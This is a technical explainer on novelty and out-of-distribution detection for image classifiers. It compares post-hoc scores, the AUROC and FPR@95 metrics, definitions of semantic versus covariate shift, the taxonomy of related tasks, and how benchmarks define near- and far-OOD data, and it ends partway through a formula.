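# Near and far distribution shift in novelty detection, and the difference between semantic and covariate shift

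## What does a novelty detector do, and how is it judged?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An input counts as in-distribution (ID) if its true class is on the list and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. Detectors catch inputs that plainly differ from the training data, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier, far more reliably than inputs that closely resemble it, such as an unseen species of a known animal. Both examples are semantic shift, in which new classes appear, whereas covariate shift changes how known classes look or read.

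### Why a classifier needs a way to decline

An ordinary classifier has no output that means "none of these". A model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, bird, truck and so on), assigns one of those ten classes to any image it receives. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption, under which inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Users often break that assumption. In one of their examples, people upload selfies to a food classifier, which should reject them but instead labels each one as a dish. In the other, a car meets a scene unlike anything in its training and should warn the driver and hand over control.

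A classifier's confidence is a limited safeguard because it can be high even on inputs unlike the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and on average the network assigned 91% probability to whichever digit it picked. They called such failures silent and worried that a diagnostic model could make confident mistakes on hard cases that it should pass to a doctor. A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system can switch to a conservative fallback or defer to human judgment, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) describe in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

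Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs some forty detection methods under common conditions, write the set-up as a rule placed on top of a classifier $f$:

$$G(x) = \text{OOD if } S(x; f) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{ID if } S(x; f) < \lambda$$

Here $S$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the threshold. The system reports the classifier's answer if the rule gives ID and withholds it if the rule gives OOD. Many other papers reverse the sign so that a high score means "familiar", but the two conventions are equivalent. The formulas below all follow OpenOOD's convention, in which a higher score means more novel.

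### What the scores are made of

A neural classifier passes its input through a series of layers. The last layer but one produces the feature vector $h$, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the input. The final layer holds a set of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and combines them with the feature vector into one raw number per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$$

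The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves softmax unchanged. Logits of 9, 3 and 1 give the top class a probability of 99.7%, and so do logits of 5, −1 and −3. The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel explain why near-certain predictions are frequent.

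The five basic scores all work on an already trained classifier, without retraining it; the field calls such scores post-hoc detectors. The oldest of them in this literature is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_k p_k$$

Low confidence in the top class counts as a sign of novelty. The score only has to rank inputs, so it can still be useful even with 91% confidence on pure noise. In random pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time.

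MSP runs into trouble when many classes look alike. ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many that are hard to tell apart, and a classifier that cannot decide between two of them splits its probability and looks unsure about a perfectly familiar object. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore dropped the softmax step and used the maximum logit:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = -\max_k z_k$$

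If two rival classes each have a logit of 9, this score stays the same, but the top probability falls to about a half. Hendrycks and colleagues found that switching from the top probability to this score made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where AUROC, a ranking measure defined below, rose from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a classifier trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

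The maximum logit is still a common baseline. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call it the simplest and most powerful method and report that their own method improves on it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead favours softmax confidence, computed after dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature, because the softmax denominator uses all the logits and the maximum logit is only one of them. Which score works better probably depends on the model and the data.

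The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, also uses every logit but keeps their absolute level:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, the energy score is close to the negative of the maximum logit whenever one class dominates. Liu and colleagues showed that the logarithm of the top softmax probability, the quantity MSP uses, equals the energy plus the maximum logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so much of the useful signal cancels in the sum. In their example, the classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD test sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 51%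 with MSP to 33% with energy. On texture images, however, energy ranked the two groups slightly worse than MSP did.

Two further scores leave the logits alone and measure distance between feature vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features spread around those means. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

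$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for less in directions where the training examples vary more. The justification is that if the feature vectors of each class formed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same covariance for every class, the best classifier would have exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier's features need not form such clouds, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real feature vectors and rejected the bell shape.

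Sun and colleagues make no assumption about shape. They scale each feature vector to length one, writing it $\hat h$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, $\hat h_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour score accepted an average of 29% of OOD images, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance, again with 95% of ID images accepted. The system must store a feature vector for every training example and search through them. Sun and colleagues point to software that does this search in milliseconds, but Zhang and colleagues timed detectors side by side and list the method among those that can increase running time by orders of magnitude.

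### Threshold, AUROC and FPR@95

A stricter threshold flags more novel inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. Developers usually set the threshold using only ID data, at the level that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, because they cannot know in advance what novel inputs will appear.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

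FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the "positive" group correctly. It measures the share of the other group that the detector misclassifies. Authors differ on which group is positive. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. AUROC is the same under either choice.

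A small model shows how the two measures relate. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean $d$ and the same spread. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point),

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \text{FPR@95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

In a standard normal distribution, 95% of values lie below 1.645. The two versions of FPR@95 agree when the spreads are equal, because the two distributions are then mirror images of each other, but not when the spreads differ, as the last row shows.

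| OOD scores | AUROC | Novel inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones are | Familiar inputs flagged when 95% of novel ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| mean 2.5, standard deviation 1 | 96% | 20% | 20% |
| mean 2.5, standard deviation 2 | 87% | 33% | 79% |

An AUROC of 76% counts as "fair" by a rule of thumb that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer but call debatable. A detector of this kind, set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, still lets through about three in four novel inputs. An FPR@95 quoted without its convention can also mislead, since the 33% and 79% in the last row describe the same detector under different conventions.

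Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and a detector can accept more OOD inputs than the equal-spread model predicts. Lee and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier with images of house numbers as the OOD set and found an AUROC of 89.88%. At that AUROC, the model predicts that a detector that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images will also accept about 44% of the house numbers, but in the experiment it accepted 68%.

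Neither measure depends on how rare novel inputs are. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are novel and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, the detector raises 495 false alarms. In the first row of the table, it also catches 26 novel inputs, so about 5% of the inputs it flags are novel. In the second row, it catches 80 novel inputs, and the share rises to about 14%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is poorly suited to such imbalanced cases, and they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common each group is.

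### Near and far, informally

The size of $d$ depends heavily on the kind of novelty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count a photograph of an apple from CIFAR-100 as near-OOD. Apples are not among the ten classes, but the picture is a small colour photograph of an object, like the training images, and both datasets come from the same larger collection. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD because it differs from the training images in both subject and low-level statistics. On ImageNet-1K, which has its own near and far test sets, they measured an AUROC for MSP of 85.23% on the far group and 76.02% on the near group, which almost exactly matches the first row of the table.

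## How do anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection relate?

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, images of an apple and a house number both belong to new classes. Benchmarks for open-set recognition traditionally test on images like the apple, and benchmarks for OOD detection on images like the house number. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection are related tasks, and "novelty detection" can mean either the whole family or one task within it. According to Yang and colleagues, the five fields developed in isolation, and subtle differences between their definitions confuse researchers and practitioners. The definitions differ first in how they treat semantic and covariate shift.

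### What changes in a semantic shift

Let $X$ stand for an input and $Y$ for its label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. $P(X)$ describes the inputs alone, $P(Y)$ describes the labels alone, and $P(Y \mid X)$ gives the probability of each label for a particular input. Yang and colleagues separate the shifts by whether $P(Y)$ changes between training and use:

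$$\text{covariate shift: } P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \quad P_{\text{train}}(Y) = P_{\text{test}}(Y)$$

$$\text{semantic shift: } P_{\text{train}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(Y)$$

A semantic shift normally changes $P(X)$ too, because pictures of a new class are also new pictures.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. If one photograph in ten now shows a fox, $P(\text{fox})$ has risen from zero to 10%, so this definition counts the change as a semantic shift. But the definition also covers cases with nothing unfamiliar to detect. If the classifier moves from a clinic that treats equal numbers of dogs and cats to one where nine patients in ten are dogs, $P(Y)$ changes although no new animal appears. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases in their definition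 of OOD detection by adding that OOD inputs must not share labels with the training data.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, look for the change in the conditional distribution instead. Writing $C$ for the label, they define:

$$\text{covariate shift: } P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \quad P_{\text{train}}(C \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(C \mid X)$$

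$$\text{semantic shift: } P_{\text{train}}(X) = P_{\text{test}}(X), \quad P_{\text{train}}(C \mid X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(C \mid X)$$

The fox does not fit this definition of semantic shift. If $P(X)$ stays the same, fox photographs were as common in the training data as they are in use, and only their label has changed. This could happen if annotators filed foxes under "dog" for a year and then gave them their own class, but the classifier would already have seen many foxes, and the problem would be relabelling. If the fox is unseen, $P(X)$ has changed, and the case looks more like covariate shift as Wang and colleagues define it. On that reading $P(C \mid X)$ has not changed, because someone who knows animals would have called the picture a fox at any time.

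Tamang and colleagues drop the requirement that $P(X)$ stay fixed and call any change in $P(Y \mid X)$ a semantic shift, whether or not the inputs also change. This definition covers the fox example, but only with an extra assumption, because the training data contain no foxes and so don't determine label probabilities for a fox photograph. The assumption is that dog and cat were the only labels available at training time, so the photograph would have been labeled one or the other then and is labeled a fox now.

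*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) classifies both label shift and concept shift as semantic shift. In a label shift, $P(Y)$ changes, for instance because a new class appears, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. The unseen fox is an example. In a concept shift, $P(X)$ stays the same but the meaning of a label changes, as with the relabelled foxes. Papers don't use these terms consistently, and Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" to mean semantic shift in general.

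Wang and colleagues offer a second definition, which suits their experiments better than their first. They describe an image by its attributes. Semantic attributes determine the image's class, and covariate attributes can vary without changing the class. For a fox, the muzzle and tail would be semantic attributes and the snow behind it a covariate one. A shift is semantic if the distribution of semantic attributes changes and covariate if the distribution of covariate attributes does. Someone must decide beforehand which attributes determine the class, which is easy for the fox but hard when the classes are fine-grained or in dispute.

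All of these formulas describe whole streams of data, but a detector has to judge one photograph at a time. In practice, researchers use class membership instead, so their experiments differ less than the formulas do. Wang and colleagues, for example, build their semantic-shift tests from classes that the classifier never saw.

### Four divisions that sort the tasks

The names have separate histories. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in anomalies back to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". Wang and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Walter Scheirer and colleagues with coining "open-set recognition", and Hendrycks and Gimpel with formalising OOD detection. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, when Hendrycks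 and Gimpel presented their softmax baseline at a conference. Yang and colleagues also bring the five fields together by sorting them according to four distinctions.

**Covariate or semantic shift.** Sensory anomaly detection looks for covariate shift, where the object is still the same kind of thing but its surface or image has changed, as with a forged painting or a faulty part on an assembly line. Its best-known benchmark, MVTec-AD, consists of industrial inspection images. Semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and mainstream OOD detection all look for new classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, which should flag steaks, rice and cats as anomalies but ignore the difference between French and American hotdogs. The two kinds of anomaly detection use overlapping methods, since both shifts change $P(X)$ and a detector sensitive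 to one often responds to the other.

Novelty detection can be tested with one known class or several. In a standard one-class test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detector learns one digit and must flag the other nine. In the multi-class version, it learns the first six digits and must flag the other four. Most of the scores described so far need the multi-class version because they rely on a classifier. With a single class, softmax always gives that class a probability of 100%, so MSP gives every input the same score. Yang and colleagues treat semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection as the same problem and say they differ mainly in attitude. An anomaly is usually an error or a fraud to catch, whereas a novelty is something to learn from, for instance in planetary exploration or when a model adds new classes over time.

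These tasks differ in whether the system must also classify the known inputs. Multi-class novelty detection only has to separate known from new. Open-set recognition uses the same split of six known and four new digits, but the system must also classify the six correctly. OOD detection normally requires this too, except in methods that model how likely an input is and don't use a classifier.

In every task so far, the detector is trained on one set of data and then applied to new inputs one by one. Outlier detection has no separate training stage. It takes all the observations at once, treats the majority as normal, and flags those that differ from the majority through either semantic or covariate shift. It is often used to clean a dataset before training a model on it.

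Open-set recognition and OOD detection fall on the same side of all four divisions. Yang and colleagues explicitly say that the two tackle the same problem, and the differences they list are mostly conventions. Open-set benchmarks split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas OOD benchmarks treat one dataset as known and others as unknown. Open-set researchers discourage extra training data because they want a theoretically guaranteed bound on the risk of accepting unknown inputs, while OOD researchers often train on supplied outliers. OOD detection also covers more kinds of learning problem, such as multi-label image classification.

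The table below applies the taxonomy to five test images and a classifier trained on clear daylight photographs of dogs and cats. In the one-class column, dogs are the only known class. For outlier detection, the pool is the training photographs plus the five test images.

| Test image | Sensory anomaly detection | Semantic anomaly or one-class novelty detection | Multi-class novelty detection | Open-set recognition and OOD detection | Outlier detection |
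|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clear daylight | accept | accept | accept | accept, label "dog" | accept |
| Cat, clear daylight | accept | flag | accept | accept, label "cat" | accept |
| Dog, blurred and at night | flag | accept | accept | accept, label "dog" | flag |
| Fox, clear daylight | outside the task | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| House number | outside the task | flag | flag | flag | flag |

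The tasks differ most on the blurred dog, and not everyone accepts the answer in the OOD column. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious model may reject anything unlike its training data. Sensory anomaly detection assumes that no new classes appear, so its definition doesn't cover the fox, though a detector of this type would probably react to the house number. The answers in the outlier column depend on the pool, so the fox would no longer be an outlier if a thousand of the pooled photographs showed foxes.

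The fox and the house number have the same entry in every column because the taxonomy classifies inputs by what a system should do with them, not by how hard they are to recognise. The difference in difficulty appears only in the choice of test data, where open-set benchmarks tend to use inputs like the fox and OOD benchmarks tend to use inputs like the house number.

### Other ways of drawing the boundaries

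Salehi and colleagues define these tasks differently. In their account, open-set recognition means training a model on $K$ of a dataset's $N$ classes and testing it on all $N$. Novelty detection is the extreme case where $K = 1$. Anomaly detection differs from both because its training data is uncleaned and may therefore contain some abnormal examples.

The two schemes can give different names to the same task, such as detecting scratched metal parts. Yang and colleagues would call this sensory anomaly detection, because a scratched part is still the same kind of part. Salehi and colleagues would call it novelty detection if an inspector has removed every photograph of a scratched part from the training data, and anomaly detection if some may remain. Their distinction matters to an engineer because a method for uncleaned data has to identify the normal examples itself. But it is independent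 of the difference between covariate and semantic shift, so the two surveys can use the same word for different problems.

The surveys agree on how open-set recognition and OOD detection relate. Salehi and colleagues find that several of the tasks have very similar set-ups but differ in their test protocols. They add that the definition of open-set recognition doesn't require the unknown classes to come from the same dataset as the known ones. They also point out that, because the fields were separate, researchers in each one mistook the same idea for a new one. The idea was to improve a detector by using outliers from other datasets, and it appeared as "outlier exposure", "background modeling" and semi-supervised anomaly detection.

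A 2024 revision of the taxonomy covers vision-language models, which connect images with text and so let a user set up a classifier by typing the class names. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, counted the papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that applied such models to each task. They found thirteen on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition. They conclude that open-set recognition has merged into a harder form of OOD detection, which likewise splits one dataset into known and unknown classes. Research on one-class semantic anomaly detection declined because CLIP, the main model in this field, already scores around 99% on the usual datasets.

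Miyai and colleagues also change what "in-distribution" means. They define an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, because CLIP was trained on such a wide range of images that resemblance to its training data is no longer a useful test. A fox is therefore OOD if the user typed only "dog" and "cat", even though CLIP may have seen thousands of foxes in training.

Hodge and colleagues use another reference point, the operating domain, which is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed and approved a system. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside this domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, even if the training data held too few examples for the model to learn the sign. Hodge and colleagues count such a sign as OOD for the model but not for the operating domain. A statement that an input is OOD is therefore incomplete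 without its reference, whether that is the training data, a list of class names or an approved operating domain. In most systems, the house number gets the same label under all three references. The labels differ for rare examples of known classes and for classes that a pretrained model has seen but the user has not listed.

The name "open-set recognition" is still in use after the merger that Miyai and colleagues describe, which concerned only work with vision-language models. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) uses it in its title. *Open Horizons* (2025) defines an open-set problem with six of the CIFAR-10 classes as known and calls the unknown images "OOD" in the same definition, so the two vocabularies now mix.

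### Do open-set methods work on OOD benchmarks, and the reverse?

If open-set recognition and OOD detection are the same problem, methods from one field should work on the benchmarks of the other. Wang and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from scratch in three ways. The first was ordinary classifier training. The second was ARPL+CS, an open-set method that learns "reciprocal points" lying far from every known class. The third was outlier exposure (OE), an OOD method that trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a supplied set of outliers. They then applied scores from both fields to each network.

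The OOD tests used all of CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes, as the unknown. There were four open-set tests. One split the CIFAR-10 classes into known and unknown, and another did the same with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The other two used four CIFAR-10 classes as known and either 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown. One network was used for all six OOD datasets, but each open-set test needed its own because the known classes differed. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for each group of tests over five runs.

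| Score | Ordinary training: OOD | Ordinary training: open-set | ARPL+CS: OOD | ARPL+CS: open-set | OE: OOD | OE: open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.41 | 88.90 | 93.07 | 91.27 | 98.57 | 93.24 |
| Maximum logit | 94.38 | 90.32 | 95.05 | 92.30 | 98.58 | 93.63 |
| Energy | 94.53 | 90.34 | 95.18 | 91.72 | 98.57 | 92.84 |
| GODIN | 97.21 | 86.21 | 94.41 | 90.68 | 89.84 | 88.87 |
| Maximum logit with ReAct | 93.26 | 90.01 | 95.04 | 91.43 | 86.89 | 93.00 |
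| SEM | 73.74 | 42.26 | 76.70 | 39.14 | 97.16 | 32.61 |

The simple scores carry over well between OOD detection and open-set recognition. With ordinary training, the energy score, which comes from OOD research, beats MSP by about 1.1 points on the OOD datasets and 1.4 points on the open-set tests. ARPL+CS, which comes from open-set research, improves the results of the maximum logit score on both. The field a method comes from means little. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit for OOD detection in 2019, but Wang and colleagues list it as an open-set method, citing a 2022 paper.

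Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between performance on open-set recognition and on OOD detection. They support this with a plot and a fitted line, where each training method's results are averaged over the scoring rules, but they give no correlation coefficient. This averaging obscures several cases in which a particular score does well on only one of the two tasks. With ordinary training, GODIN, which rescales the logits by a learned temperature, is the best score on OOD data but is 2.7 points behind MSP on the open-set tests. ReAct, which caps unusually high activations inside the network, lowers the outlier-exposed classifier's performance by almost 12 points on OOD data but by less than one point on open-set data.

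SEM, a score from research on full-spectrum detection, is the most extreme case. On the outlier-exposed classifier, its AUROC is 97.16% on OOD data but 32.61% on the open-set tests (averaged over three of them, because it took too much computation on TinyImageNet). An AUROC below 50% means that SEM usually ranks the unknown classes as more familiar than the known ones. CLIP also breaks the pattern in part, because it falls on the fitted line when Wang and colleagues train only a final layer on its features but not when they fine-tune it or use it without further training.

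*TriScore* (2026) introduces a post-hoc OOD detector and also tests it and other detectors on four open-set splits, two from CIFAR, one from TinyImageNet and one from MNIST. Averaged over the four, energy reaches an AUROC of 84.6% and MSP 83.4%, a gap close to the one in the open-set tests of Wang and colleagues. The new detector scores 83.47%, behind nearest-neighbour distance at 84.85%, and the paper acknowledges that open-set performance is not the strongest reason to adopt it.

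These results give little reason to keep the literatures on open-set and OOD methods separate. A researcher who proposes a score for OOD detection should compare it with open-set methods and test it on open-set splits, because a score that does well on average in one setting can still fail in the other, as SEM does. The only difference in principle is that open-set researchers discourage the use of extra training data. Results for methods that use such data should therefore go in separate tables, which OOD research needs anyway.

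Wang and colleagues do want to separate the two kinds of shift, and their test of network activations suggests why. House numbers already produce unusual activations in the early layers, which respond to textures and edges, whereas held-out CIFAR-10 classes look like the training images until the later layers. An OOD benchmark that uses house numbers therefore mixes new classes with new image statistics. Wang and colleagues propose using "open-set recognition" for detecting semantic shift and "OOD detection" for detecting covariate shift. This contradicts Yang and colleagues, for whom both fields look for new classes. It would also make "OOD detection" the name for flagging known classes under unfamiliar conditions, the one task whose value people dispute. Measuring the two shifts separately is informative and matters more than what each task is called.

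Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on covariate shift and semantic shift separately. Replacing MSP with energy raised the AUROC from 80.53% to 87.04% on artistic renditions of known classes, and from 64.63% to 68.05% on corrupted photographs of them. On photographs of unseen classes, the same change slightly lowered the AUROC, from 80.16% to 79.76% on an easier set and from 75.01% to 74.96% on a harder one. Energy would score higher than MSP on a benchmark that mixed these images, and a reader could easily mistake that for progress in recognising new classes.

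## What makes a shift near or far, and can nearness be measured?

Wang and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifier on an easier and a harder set of unseen classes, which requires a way to tell which unseen classes are close to the known ones. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the choice of outlier dataset subjective. They define near-OOD as cases where the known and unknown data are meaningfully similar and far-OOD as cases where they are unrelated, and they expect near cases to be more common in practice. For example, a system that detects diseases will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but seldom a completely broken sensor. Researchers have turned "meaningfully similar" into several working rules, which give conflicting answers even for the most widely used datasets.

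### Similar content

The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines its near and far groups by the type of shift. A near-OOD dataset differs from the training data only through semantic shift, and a far-OOD dataset adds an obvious covariate shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues keep almost the same groups but justify them by what the images show, so an apple counts as near and a house number as far.

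Few datasets show purely semantic shift. CIFAR-100 comes close because it shares its source with CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet has a different source, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that the covariate shift in their near groups is low. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR data.

The rule gives odd results for simpler training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues put Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the near group for a classifier of handwritten digits because its background style resembles that of the digits. They put it in the far group for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Clothing is no closer in meaning to digits than mountains are, so "near" here describes an image's appearance rather than its meaning.

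Novel data with content similar to the known data isn't always harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects the near group slightly better than the far group (AUROC of 80.27% versus 77.76%).

*FlowCon* (2024), a paper that introduces a detector, calls CIFAR-10 images near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier because they show covariate shift with no change in meaning. It reserves far-OOD for pairs with semantic shift. Under OpenOOD's definitions, images with no change in meaning would not be OOD at all. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, *FlowCon* treats CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far because it says the two datasets share classes, but Winkens and colleagues state that the classes are mutually exclusive. Two papers can therefore report "near-OOD" results on the same pair of datasets and mean different things.

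### Low detector scores

The classes of ImageNet-1K are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it "hard or ambiguous" to define nearness from the meaning of the labels. They instead grouped outlier datasets by how well detectors performed on them, with the difficult datasets in the near group. The near group consists of SSB-hard, described below, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images selected by hand. The far group consists of iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures and OpenImage-O (general photographs).

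Zhang and colleagues then report that detectors often score much lower on the near group, and they conclude that the two groups differ in difficulty for all detectors. This is circular as evidence that near-OOD is harder, because datasets are placed in the near group for their low scores. Suppose that five outlier datasets are equally hard and that a detector's AUROCs on them, 82%, 84%, 85%, 86% and 88%, differ only by luck. If the two lowest become the near group, it averages 83% and the far group averages 86.3%.

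On ImageNet-1K, the gap for MSP is about nine points and the datasets contain thousands of images, so the gap is probably not due to chance. The datasets seem to differ in difficulty, but sorting them by score can't show why. The hard ones may resemble ImageNet more closely, or be hard for another reason, such as containing stray photographs of known classes.

The groups have also changed over time. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, the ImageNet far group was Textures, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers), while iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were in the near group. Version 1.5 puts both of them in the far group, so "near-OOD on ImageNet" refers to different photographs in the two versions. Later papers don't always mention how the groups were formed. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes OpenOOD's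 split as based on similarity to the ID data, which is true of the CIFAR groups but not of the ImageNet ones.

### Distance between classes

The circularity disappears if researchers fix the groups before they run any detector. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, did this in their Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its largest part relies on ImageNet's tree of categories, in which an elephant is a kind of mammal, a mammal a kind of vertebrate, and so on. The 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes are the known set $\mathcal{C}$, and the unknown classes come from the roughly 10,000 others in a larger version of ImageNet. For each unknown class $u$, Vaze and colleagues add up its path lengths $d$ through the tree to every known class:

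$$D(u) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} d(u, c)$$

They then sort the unknown classes by this total and choose 1,000 distant classes as the "easy" split and 1,000 close ones as the "hard" split, with 50,000 images in each.

The sum measures an unseen class's distance to all the known classes together, so it can be large even when one known class is close. Suppose the known classes are nine dog breeds and one mushroom. An unseen mushroom might be 2 steps from the known mushroom and 12 from each dog, a total of 110. A wolf might be 4 steps from each dog and 12 from the mushroom, a total of 48. By this measure, the wolf is the harder case, but the unseen mushroom is closer to a known class and may be easier to mistake for it.

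Vaze and colleagues measure nearness for birds, cars and aircraft with visible attributes instead of a tree. Every image in the bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They compare how often each attribute appears in two species to measure how similar the species are. With 100 species as the known classes, they use this similarity to sort the remaining 100 into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard ones. They combine medium and hard when reporting results.

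The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for the maximum logit and for ARPL, the reciprocal-point method, both on a ResNet-50 network.

| Known classes | Maximum logit: easy | Maximum logit: hard | ARPL: easy | ARPL: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 88.3 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| 50 aircraft types | 90.7 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 77.7 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.7 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.0 |

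Both methods score 5 to 10 points lower on the hard split in every row. The splits were made without using detector scores, so this is better evidence than OpenOOD's ImageNet groups provide that unknown classes are harder to detect when they resemble known ones. The choice of unknown classes also matters far more than their number. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Openness, an older measure of difficulty, depends only on the number of known and unknown classes, so it would not capture the difference between the splits.

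OpenOOD's SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects ImageNet's unseen classes by their distance from the known classes in the WordNet tree. One of OpenOOD's two near datasets for ImageNet is therefore classed as near for a reason other than detector scores. But the tree measures similarity in meaning, not appearance. For example, a dolphin is closer to a dog than to a shark in the tree, although it looks more like a shark in a photograph.

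### How often a trained classifier confuses the classes

Winkens and colleagues wanted a measure of visual similarity and proposed the confusion log probability (CLP). They train several classifiers on the known and outlier classes together, with correct labels for both, and then check how often these classifiers still mistake an outlier for a known class. If $\hat p^{\,j}(k \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $j$ gives class $k$ for image $x$, the average over $N_e$ classifiers is

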